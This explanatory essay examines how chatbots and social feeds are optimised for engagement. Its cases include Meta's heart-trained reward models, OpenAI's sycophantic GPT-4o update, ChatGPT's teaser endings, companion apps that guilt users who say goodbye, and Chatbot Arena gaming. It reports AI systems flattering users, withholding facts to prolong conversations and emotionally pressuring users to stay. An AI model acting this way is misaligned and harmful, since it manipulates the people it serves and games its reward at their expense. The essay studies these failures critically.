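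A reward model can also score well on a test without learning to pick the better response. Given one message with a heart and one without, Meta's reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. But the two messages came from different conversations, so it could do well by recognising a grateful user or a chat about relationships. In training, it has to tell which of several responses to the same user is best. Han and colleagues tested this ability on a public dataset of paired answers. When they kept only one answer from each pair, chosen at random, the reward model lost just 3% in accuracy at choosing between two answers. The result is only limited reassurance about training on hearts, because the random choice meant that the label had nothing to do with the prompt, and the reward model could not rely on recognising grateful users.

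Reward models become less reliable as the chatbot changes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Meta's character team trained a reward model on all its data up to November 2024. The model agreed with raters' choices in live chats 62.8% of the time for the November batch and 54.6% for the December batch, where guessing would give 50%.

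On users' conversations, the reward model rated responses from the twelfth version of the characters above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On the company's internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the chatbot into responses that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now treat a rate above 65% on users' conversations as a warning. That threshold depends heavily on one failure, and the same version also used far more emojis than usual.

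The two Meta cases went wrong for different reasons. With the twelfth version, the reward model no longer predicted engagement. With hearts, the reward model still predicted the signal fairly well after training, but the link between hearts and helpfulness weakened. The average predicted probability of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, and the actual increases of 9.7% and 28% had margins of error wide enough to include the predicted ones. Retraining on newer conversations can correct a reward model that has stopped predicting hearts, but it would not have restored the link between hearts and helpfulness.

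## Observations of chatbots in public use

In the training experiments, researchers knew which signal they had rewarded and could compare the chatbot with one trained without it. People who use a commercial chatbot see only its answers. If those answers flatter them or tempt them to keep typing, the developer may have trained the chatbot to raise engagement, but a badly worded instruction or imitation of how people write can also produce such answers.

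### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

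In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, the company explained that it trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

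In a hypothetical case, a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and predicted thumbs-up 0.1, flattery changes the total by −0.27 + 0.05 = −0.22, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, so training encourages flattery even though it still scores 0.3 lower on the primary reward.

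OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the update's sycophancy. Its offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI now also used thumbs ratings in training, so good ratings were weak evidence that the chatbot had improved in any other way.

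Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that is more critical of OpenAI than the company's own account. In the investigation's account, a version labelled "HH" won the user trials because people came back more often, and managers released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on tests. In both accounts, staff had doubts, but favourable user data outweighed them.

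#### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI's explanation that a reward signal misfired is plausible, because the company knows what it changed and had little to gain from the admission. It also fits what Meta's character team found, which was that its thumbs-up predictor gave flattery higher scores. But OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment", and it has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs ratings, which would settle the question.

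Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery, because The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. Other user signals may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

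The system prompt is another possible cause. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some people blamed a line that told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe". But Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that OpenAI later ruled this line out and described its new prompt as a temporary workaround. The new prompt's success does not show that the old one caused the problem, because a prompt can suppress behavior that came from training.

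It is therefore fairly well established that training on user approval contributed to the flattery, but it is unclear how much. There is less reason to think that OpenAI wanted its model to flatter users, because its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

### Teasing follow-up questions

Complaints about chatbots' follow-up questions predate the teasers of 2026. In 2025 Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, accused AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" by ending every answer with another question. He named no company, according to the marketing news site afaqs (2025). Later that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

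In early March 2026, ChatGPT users began to share answers that ended like clickbait. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion in which someone had asked about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut. ChatGPT ended its answer by hinting at "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, but the user would have to send another message to find out what it was.

Many people suspected that OpenAI had trained its models to withhold facts. If reinforcement learning rewards continued conversation, withholding facts is an obvious way to earn the reward.

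#### A test without a system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher then about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this suspicion by putting questions to the models without a system prompt. If the habit came from training alone, it should still have appeared.

The author asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained one. The author then asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a random selection of questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard test set. None of those 864 answers contained a teaser either.

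GPT-5.4 mini made ordinary offers of further help in 70.6% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%. An offer to draft a shopping list, for example, invites another message but does not hold back part of the answer.

The timing also suggested that the teasers came from an instruction in the system prompt. Several models on the ChatGPT website seemed to start using teasers at about the same time, and the author could still elicit them there on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can quickly change one system prompt for many models, whereas retraining them all takes longer.

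#### What the test leaves open

When none of n answers contains a teaser, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.7% for the question about raking and 0.35% for the 864 varied runs, far too low to explain a habit that users saw constantly. But 372 of the varied runs used models from Google and Anthropic, which the complaints were not about. Only 126 used GPT-5.3-Chat, which, judging by its name, is probably the closest match to the model that OpenAI later changed. For GPT-5.3-Chat alone, the limit is about 2.4%.

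The count of zero bait answers also depends on how bait is defined. The language model that classified the answers flagged three as bait, but the author read them and overruled it. The evidence on timing comes mostly from social media posts, and the author calls it speculative.

More importantly, the author did not test the same models with ChatGPT's own system prompt. The website and the API may differ in other ways, such as the exact model version or what the model knows about the user. To show that the prompt was responsible, someone would have to test the models with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

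OpenAI has confirmed the behaviour but not its cause. The 16 March entry in the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", with examples such as "You'll never believe…". The update could have involved new training or new instructions. The entry names only one model, although according to the post, several had stopped at the same time.

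The same notes include an innocent explanation, that a change meant to make answers end less abruptly may have gone too far. On 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion, OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with better "conversational flow" and fewer "unnecessary dead ends". The dates fit, but there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

#### Habits that need a prompt to appear

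The test's author concedes that training may have left the models with a latent tendency that a new prompt brought out. Something similar had happened with another verbal habit, the word "goblin", which became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. It was especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for "playful use of language".

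OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that had favoured words such as "goblin" in training. An outsider who tested the model with and without the Nerdy personality's prompt might have blamed the prompt, but OpenAI could trace the habit to the reward signal because it had the training records. OpenAI removed that signal and retired the personality. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, still used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

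Even if a chatbot's behaviour comes from its prompt, that behaviour may still result from optimisation for engagement. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay from late 2025, points out that companies often try a change on some users and keep it only if the metrics improve. Over many changes, this selects for whatever raises the metrics, even if nobody trains a model on those metrics. The essay lists needless follow-up questions among the likely results.

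It also estimates that this pressure has been weak so far, because each decision to keep or drop an update supplies at most one bit of information. Five such decisions can select among only 32 combinations, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model after scoring huge numbers of answers. A single decision can still matter a lot if the change is large, as it was with GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it tested a prompt that produced teasers or, if it did, what it measured.

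### Goodbyes in companion apps

People who use companion apps such as Chai sometimes say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to object. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified any that put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or said they would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss or described grabbing the user by the arm.

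PolyBuzz's companions used such tactics in 59% of their replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used them. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

#### The effect on people

The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults to measure the effects of such replies. In the main test of engagement, 1,161 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

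| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, average | Further time, average |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

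Every kind of pressure increased all the measures of engagement. People received replies at random, so the replies must have caused the difference. The often quoted rise of "up to 14×" is in the number of messages users sent after hinting that they were leaving, though the rounded averages in the table give a ratio of nearly 16. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, and the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half on average. The ratios are large partly because people who received a polite farewell hardly ever wrote back.

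Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave, which a metric that counts messages would record as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to the pressure, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some were polite, while others objected with messages such as "You can't stop me", especially after the companion described grabbing them.

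By contrast, all the participants in this sample who answered the hint expressed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say. The hint's wording resembles ChatGPT's teasers, and the experiment is good evidence that withholding information can extend a conversation. In the questionnaires, curiosity helped to explain the hint's effect. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five kinds of pressure, but enjoyment explained none of the increases.

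The setting was artificial in that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye instead of letting them decide. The participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A person who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel more guilt, or might have learned to ignore the pleas.

Prolonging conversations this way could also drive users away. In the last experiment, people who saw the manipulative goodbyes were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the largest effect. Participants only stated their intentions, so the number who would actually have left is unknown.

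#### The intent behind the goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues go further and conclude that some platforms actively exploit users' goodbyes. They point out that the pressure to stay appeared after only four exchanges, so it seems to be part of the apps' normal behaviour, and that companies earn more when users stay. They also see Flourish as evidence that a company's aims shape its chatbot.

These observations are consistent with deliberate design, but there could be other explanations. The team never saw the apps' instructions, reward signals or internal documents. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team talked to popular characters. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling to people because its author wanted that. Language models also learn from fiction and real conversations, in which people often protest when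 someone leaves.

Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose, audience and style as well as in how it makes money. Chai does not fit the incentive explanation well. Its makers had openly tested a reward for keeping conversations going, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used pressure. Nobody outside the company knows which reward, if any, it was using at the time of the audit.

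The audit establishes that the behaviour was common, and the experiment shows that such messages keep people talking for a while. Neither can show why the companions behaved this way. The cause matters when deciding whether to blame a company, but the effect on a user who can't get away from a conversation is the same even if the behaviour was accidental.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Developers also compete for votes on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena uses these votes to score each model. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The scores measure what visitors like, but developers now also try to raise them because high scores attract press coverage and customers.

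*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests and found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories, which may not have known they could run them.

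The highest of many noisy scores overstates quality, whether of a model or of the top post in a feed. To demonstrate this, the team secretly entered two identical copies of one of its own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size is normal chance variation, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

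How much Meta gained is unknown because the researchers could not see the scores of its private versions. Their simulations don't settle the question either, since the paper gives the benefit as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Companies can also adapt to the Arena's voters. Each contest gives a developer another prompt to learn from, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixes of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to the Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The experiment shows that a developer could specialise in the leaderboard, but it does not show that any particular company did so.

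Private tests alone do not prove that a developer intended to game the ranking. Developers normally finish with several candidate models and need some way to choose between them, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons to test them in private. The evidence about Llama 4 was more direct. Meta's launch material described the version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard as "optimized for conversationality", and the version that the public could download was a different one.

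#### The operators' reply

In a statement to TechCrunch in April 2025, the Arena's operators said that if one company submits more tests than another, this does not mean the second is treated unfairly. They also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense, since nobody else can check them. Singh and colleagues instead want every score to stay public and private versions to be limited to perhaps three at a time. Most of their team's leading members work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also have a stake in the outcome.

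The two sides disagreed less about how often each model should appear. In December 2024, after questions from Cohere's researchers, the operators had promised to show models at consistent rates. Over the next three months, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI still took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. After the paper appeared, the operators indicated they would develop a new way to choose which models to show.

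### From behaviour to cause

A suspicious behaviour is stronger evidence that a chatbot was optimised for engagement if it is rare among chatbots that were not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained its chatbot for engagement. If 60% of chatbots trained this way use teasers and 5% of others do, seeing a teaser raises that probability to 92% (0.60/0.65). If 30% of the others use teasers, because of clumsy instructions or habits copied from advertisements, the probability rises only to 67%.

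Outsiders rarely know the second percentage. They could estimate it by testing models whose developers have published their training methods. A developer can do better by removing one reward signal or one line of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops.

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot ask fewer follow-up questions, so a chatbot that asks few of them may still have been trained for engagement. Behaviour that would raise a metric is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone optimised the metric.

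## Tests of other signals and of penalties for bait

A platform can change what it rewards without knowing who is gaming it or why. Platforms and researchers have tried ranking by other signals, judging posts by their content, changing how much a signal counts, and penalising bait. Some of these changes had measurable benefits, but each creates a new way to game the ranking.

### Watch time and delayed benefits

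Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximize clicks. That year it began optimizing for both clicks and watch time. A misleading title still gets clicks but adds little watch time, because viewers who feel cheated soon leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long term. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with staff from seven platforms and presents the participants' shared conclusions alongside public evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

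Two other cases in the paper follow a similar pattern. In both, the company changed the weight on "quality", a score for the item that is the same for every viewer.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube lowers the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
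| Facebook removes many quality terms, including its clickbait penalty, for a test group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |

A small gain in loyalty can take months to outweigh a loss of daily use. Suppose a change makes each active user watch 0.5% less but lowers the share of users who quit each month from 3% to 2.9%. For almost five months, total viewing is lower than it would have been without the change. After two years, it is about 2% higher. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, so they would reject this one. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the paper who used to work at Meta, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

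The pattern is credible because the last two cases in the table compared users with a group that had a different ranking. But nobody has published the size of the later gains, and the two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's book. Companies also have more reason to talk about quality measures that worked than about ones that didn't. These tests also covered only viewers. Authors kept writing for the ranking everyone else had, so the results provide little evidence of how authors would respond.

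The tests also don't support dropping engagement altogether. In 2020, users with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The successful changes kept predicted engagement and added to it.

Creators can also inflate watch time by delaying the answer viewers came for. Someone who explains how to unblock a sink in two minutes gets less watch time than someone who promises the answer and gives it in the tenth minute.

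### Asking users

YouTube later began asking viewers to rate particular videos. Since few people answer, it trained a model to predict how other viewers would have answered, and it uses those predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. The wording of the options matters. People tend to answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

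Survey results are harder to inflate than like counts because the platform chooses whom to ask. If it surveys one view in 10,000, an author who recruits 100 friends can expect 0.01 extra answers. But the feed ranks posts by predicted answers, and authors can tailor their posts to raise the prediction. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. In the simple model with normal distributions, the post with the highest prediction out of 1,000 would get answers only 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 for the post with the best answers. Some of this gap is harmless, since a single answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks.

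Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also manipulate its own surveys, trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It was less clear whether surveys also improve retention. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, but the paper's authors knew of no clear public evidence.

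*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey that asked people, straight after a video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding the answer to a model that predicted whether the person would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth the person's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

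The team then trained a model to predict the answers. In a 14-day live test, the feed promoted videos with a predicted probability of intent to return above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, which is about three extra sessions in 10,000. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (The paper's text calls these percentage points, but sessions are a count, so percentage changes make more sense.)

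This is good evidence that the survey reduced complaints without harming engagement in the short term. It is weak evidence of lasting value, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge, because the test was short. Users who answer the question are also forecasting the company's own metric. Someone who expects to be back tomorrow for videos they wish they could stop watching should answer "very likely". An author could get higher ratings by ending every video with a promise of part two.

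Platforms can also learn from people who dismiss a post with the small X in its corner. Facebook found that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when it used them to predict dislike and added that prediction to the ranking, users rated posts 3.3% higher on "worth your time", and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. People can also use these signals to sabotage posts, and a 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help themselves or a cause. In response, platforms have capped how much such signals count, and some have looked at scoring how far to trust each user.

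### Judging what a post says

A ranker can order posts by their content instead of by users' reactions. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the For You feed as it loaded.

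A language model checked the text of each political post for eight traits, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these traits counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days with no changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds were not altered.

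Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group at the end, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals that come close to zero, but the shifts are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. In surveys inside the feed, anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, falling among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rising among those who saw more. These emotional effects had gone by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

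A platform would also want to know what the change does to engagement.

| | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Posts reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small. That conclusion is too strong for reshares, which were 38% lower than in the control group in one experiment and twice as high in the other. An experiment of this size cannot rule out a loss that a platform would care about, such as YouTube's early loss of 0.5% of watch time.

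The people who wrote the posts did not know about the test, so they had no reason to adapt. If X ranked this way for everyone, they could move an insult from the text into an image, or limit a post to three of the eight traits. The classifier could also misjudge honest posts, for instance by mistaking an article about a politician's threats for the threats themselves.

#### A second score beside the likes

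A platform could also leave the ranking alone and show users a judgement of quality. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had GPT-4o score Reddit comments from 0 to 10 on principles from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive participation. They asked 496 people which of four ready-made comments they would most like to post on a political question. Two of the comments were popular but had low AI scores, and two were the reverse. Each participant answered four questions and saw different scores beside the comments each time.

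| Scores on display | Choices that favoured the AI's preferred comments |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| AI score only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Showing popularity scores drew people towards comments that the AI rated poorly, and adding the AI score cancelled this out. But showing both scores was not significantly better than showing neither, so a platform could apparently get the same benefit by hiding the popularity scores.

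The experiment is also partly circular. Wu and Zhao showed participants the AI's rating as an "Expert Score" and then used the same rating to judge their choices, so they may have measured little more than willingness to follow a label. Participants wrote nothing and had no audience to lose. Real authors who could see such a score could revise a draft until it rose. One comment that began "Excellent point" earned a 7, and authors would soon learn to add those words to the start of an insult.

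### X's boost for mutual follows

X made a narrower change in July 2026, when it gave more weight to posts between people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said the algorithm had been missing this information, so friends appeared less often in people's replies, which had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the announcement and reactions from users, many of whom were delighted. Some found that their feeds now contained almost nothing but mutual follows and asked to see some strangers again.

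The blogger thezvi also counted posts and found that followed accounts supplied 27% of the feed in April and 37% of the first 300 posts after the change. These figures come from one person's feed, measured months apart on a platform that is always changing, and they cover all followed accounts, not just mutual follows. Bier's undocumented claim of a sharp fall in ragebait would matter much more if someone confirmed it.

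The boost gives users a reason to collect mutual follows. With the August weights, a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.10 to the score of an ordinary post and 0.40 to the score of a post by a mutual follow. The increase still depends on the predicted chance of a reply, so thousands of mutual follows who never reply would do little. But a user can collect both follows and replies by offering to follow everyone who replies to a post.

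### Penalties for asking

Two days after Moon reported that X would boost friends' replies, Bier announced a penalty for soliciting engagement. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that accounts that do so three or more times are removed from the programme that shares revenue with authors, and that X's policy team considers suspending them. Grok, X's AI system, identifies these accounts. X had already stopped counting replies towards authors' pay, hoping to end "reply rings", in which people reply to each other for money (VentureBeat, 2026).

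Losing pay does not deter an author who wants only attention. For that, X has built labels that affect the ranking.

#### What the labels do

On 19 November X added labels to its code for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. Since the early December release, the system has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed. X says that if a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted" when the system ranks it. Grok assigns the labels regardless of account size.

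The last switch, inside the ranking step, is not in the public code. The penalty is probably active, because X would have little reason to look up 200 labels for every feed and then ignore them. But X could also be testing the penalty on a fraction of users, or only recording what the penalty would have done. No one has published a measurement of its effect on bait.

If the penalty is active, it sharply lowers the scores of posts that depend on replies. The provocative post B in the earlier example scored 0.11 with the August weights. Without reply points, it scores 0.01, well below the pleasant post A at 0.05.

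Whether the penalty deters authors depends on how much bait Grok catches. Suppose bait raises the chance of a reply from 0.5% to 2%. A labelled post gets no reply points, and an unlabelled one gets four times the usual number. Bait then still raises an author's average reply points if Grok catches less than 75% of it. The threat of suspension makes bait less attractive. Deterring tricks can also have the side effect that Immorlica and colleagues found, in which authors lower the quality of their posts.

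#### False positives

If bait is rare, many of the posts that even an accurate classifier labels as bait will be innocent. Suppose 2% of posts are reply bait, and Grok labels 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Then 35% of the labelled posts are innocent. The posts most likely to be mislabelled are from people who really do want replies, such as someone asking neighbours to recommend a plumber.

X has already had to correct its related labels for spam in replies. The "fast reply spam" label applies to replies posted within seconds and lasts 30 days. In late November X exempted people answering a post that had mentioned them by name, and in December it also exempted people answering someone who had replied to them. A week before the December change, X's own software test had required the system not to exempt these exchanges, so ordinary conversations could have earned the label. However, two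 accounts that agree to answer each other would also seem to qualify for the exemption.

Some accounts get more lenient treatment. The blogger onyxdigital (2026) found that the reply-spam code released in August had a threshold at 1,000 followers and exempted certain accounts, including those with a grey badge. Such rules limit the damage from mistakes about prominent people, but they also make exempt accounts more valuable to spammers.

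X withholds the instructions it gives its reply-spam classifier, as onyxdigital points out. This makes evasion harder, but it also prevents honest users from finding out what went wrong. According to Social Media Today, X has tried to help them with a tool that shows labels that might limit the visibility of their posts or accounts. If the tool covers the bait labels, authors could use it to test their wording until the label no longer appears. They could also stop asking for replies and instead make deliberate mistakes for readers to correct, which are much harder to detect because they look like honest ones.

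thezvi suggests that Grok should read the replies as well and estimate whether each person is glad the original post exists. Angry replies would then count for little or against the post. This would catch provocation that contains no request, and it would not require a guess about the author's intent. But it would also punish an accurate report that people hate to read, and friends could defeat it by leaving cheerful replies.

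### The same choices in training a chatbot

Developers who train chatbots on user signals can weaken the signal in a similar way. Suppose the user signal has a weight of w and helpfulness has a weight of 1 − w. If a trick raises the user signal by g and lowers the helpfulness score by h, training favours the trick when

w > h / (g + h)

Flattery that adds 0.5 to the signal score and takes 0.3 off the helpfulness score raises the weighted total only if w is above 0.375. A trick that adds the same amount but takes only 0.02 off helpfulness raises the total at any weight above about 0.04. A lower weight therefore stops the tricks that most reduce the helpfulness score but leaves those that barely reduce it. Meta's training on hearts fits this pattern. The version with a weight of 0.1 got about a third as many extra hearts as the version with 0.3, but more than 60% as many extra goodbyes.

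The alternative is to set a minimum level of helpfulness, H₀, and raise the user signal as far as possible without going below it. In practice, the developer can give helpfulness a weight λ that changes after each step of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H₀ − H))

Here H is the current average helpfulness score and η controls how quickly the weight changes. The weight on helpfulness grows when H is below the minimum and shrinks when H is above it. The developer can decide directly how much helpfulness to give up instead of guessing a weight. A minimum of 1.40 would have ruled out Meta's version with the higher weight on hearts, which scored 1.28, and allowed the other, which scored 1.46.

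However, the chatbot tends to end up at the minimum, because training sacrifices any helpfulness above it to gain more hearts. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If the minimum lets average helpfulness fall by 0.05, a chatbot could lower the score by 2.5 for the 2% of users who are easiest to mislead and leave everyone else's answers unchanged. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to single out a group of that size. Separate minimums for different groups would help only if the developer knew which groups to check. Another reward model also usually scores helpfulness, and the chatbot can learn to fool it during training.

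Feeds could use a similar rule, for example by raising engagement only while predicted survey answers stay above some level. The main difference is that a developer can undo a failed remedy by going back to an earlier version of the model and training it again, while authors who have learned to write bait still know how after the platform changes its formula back.
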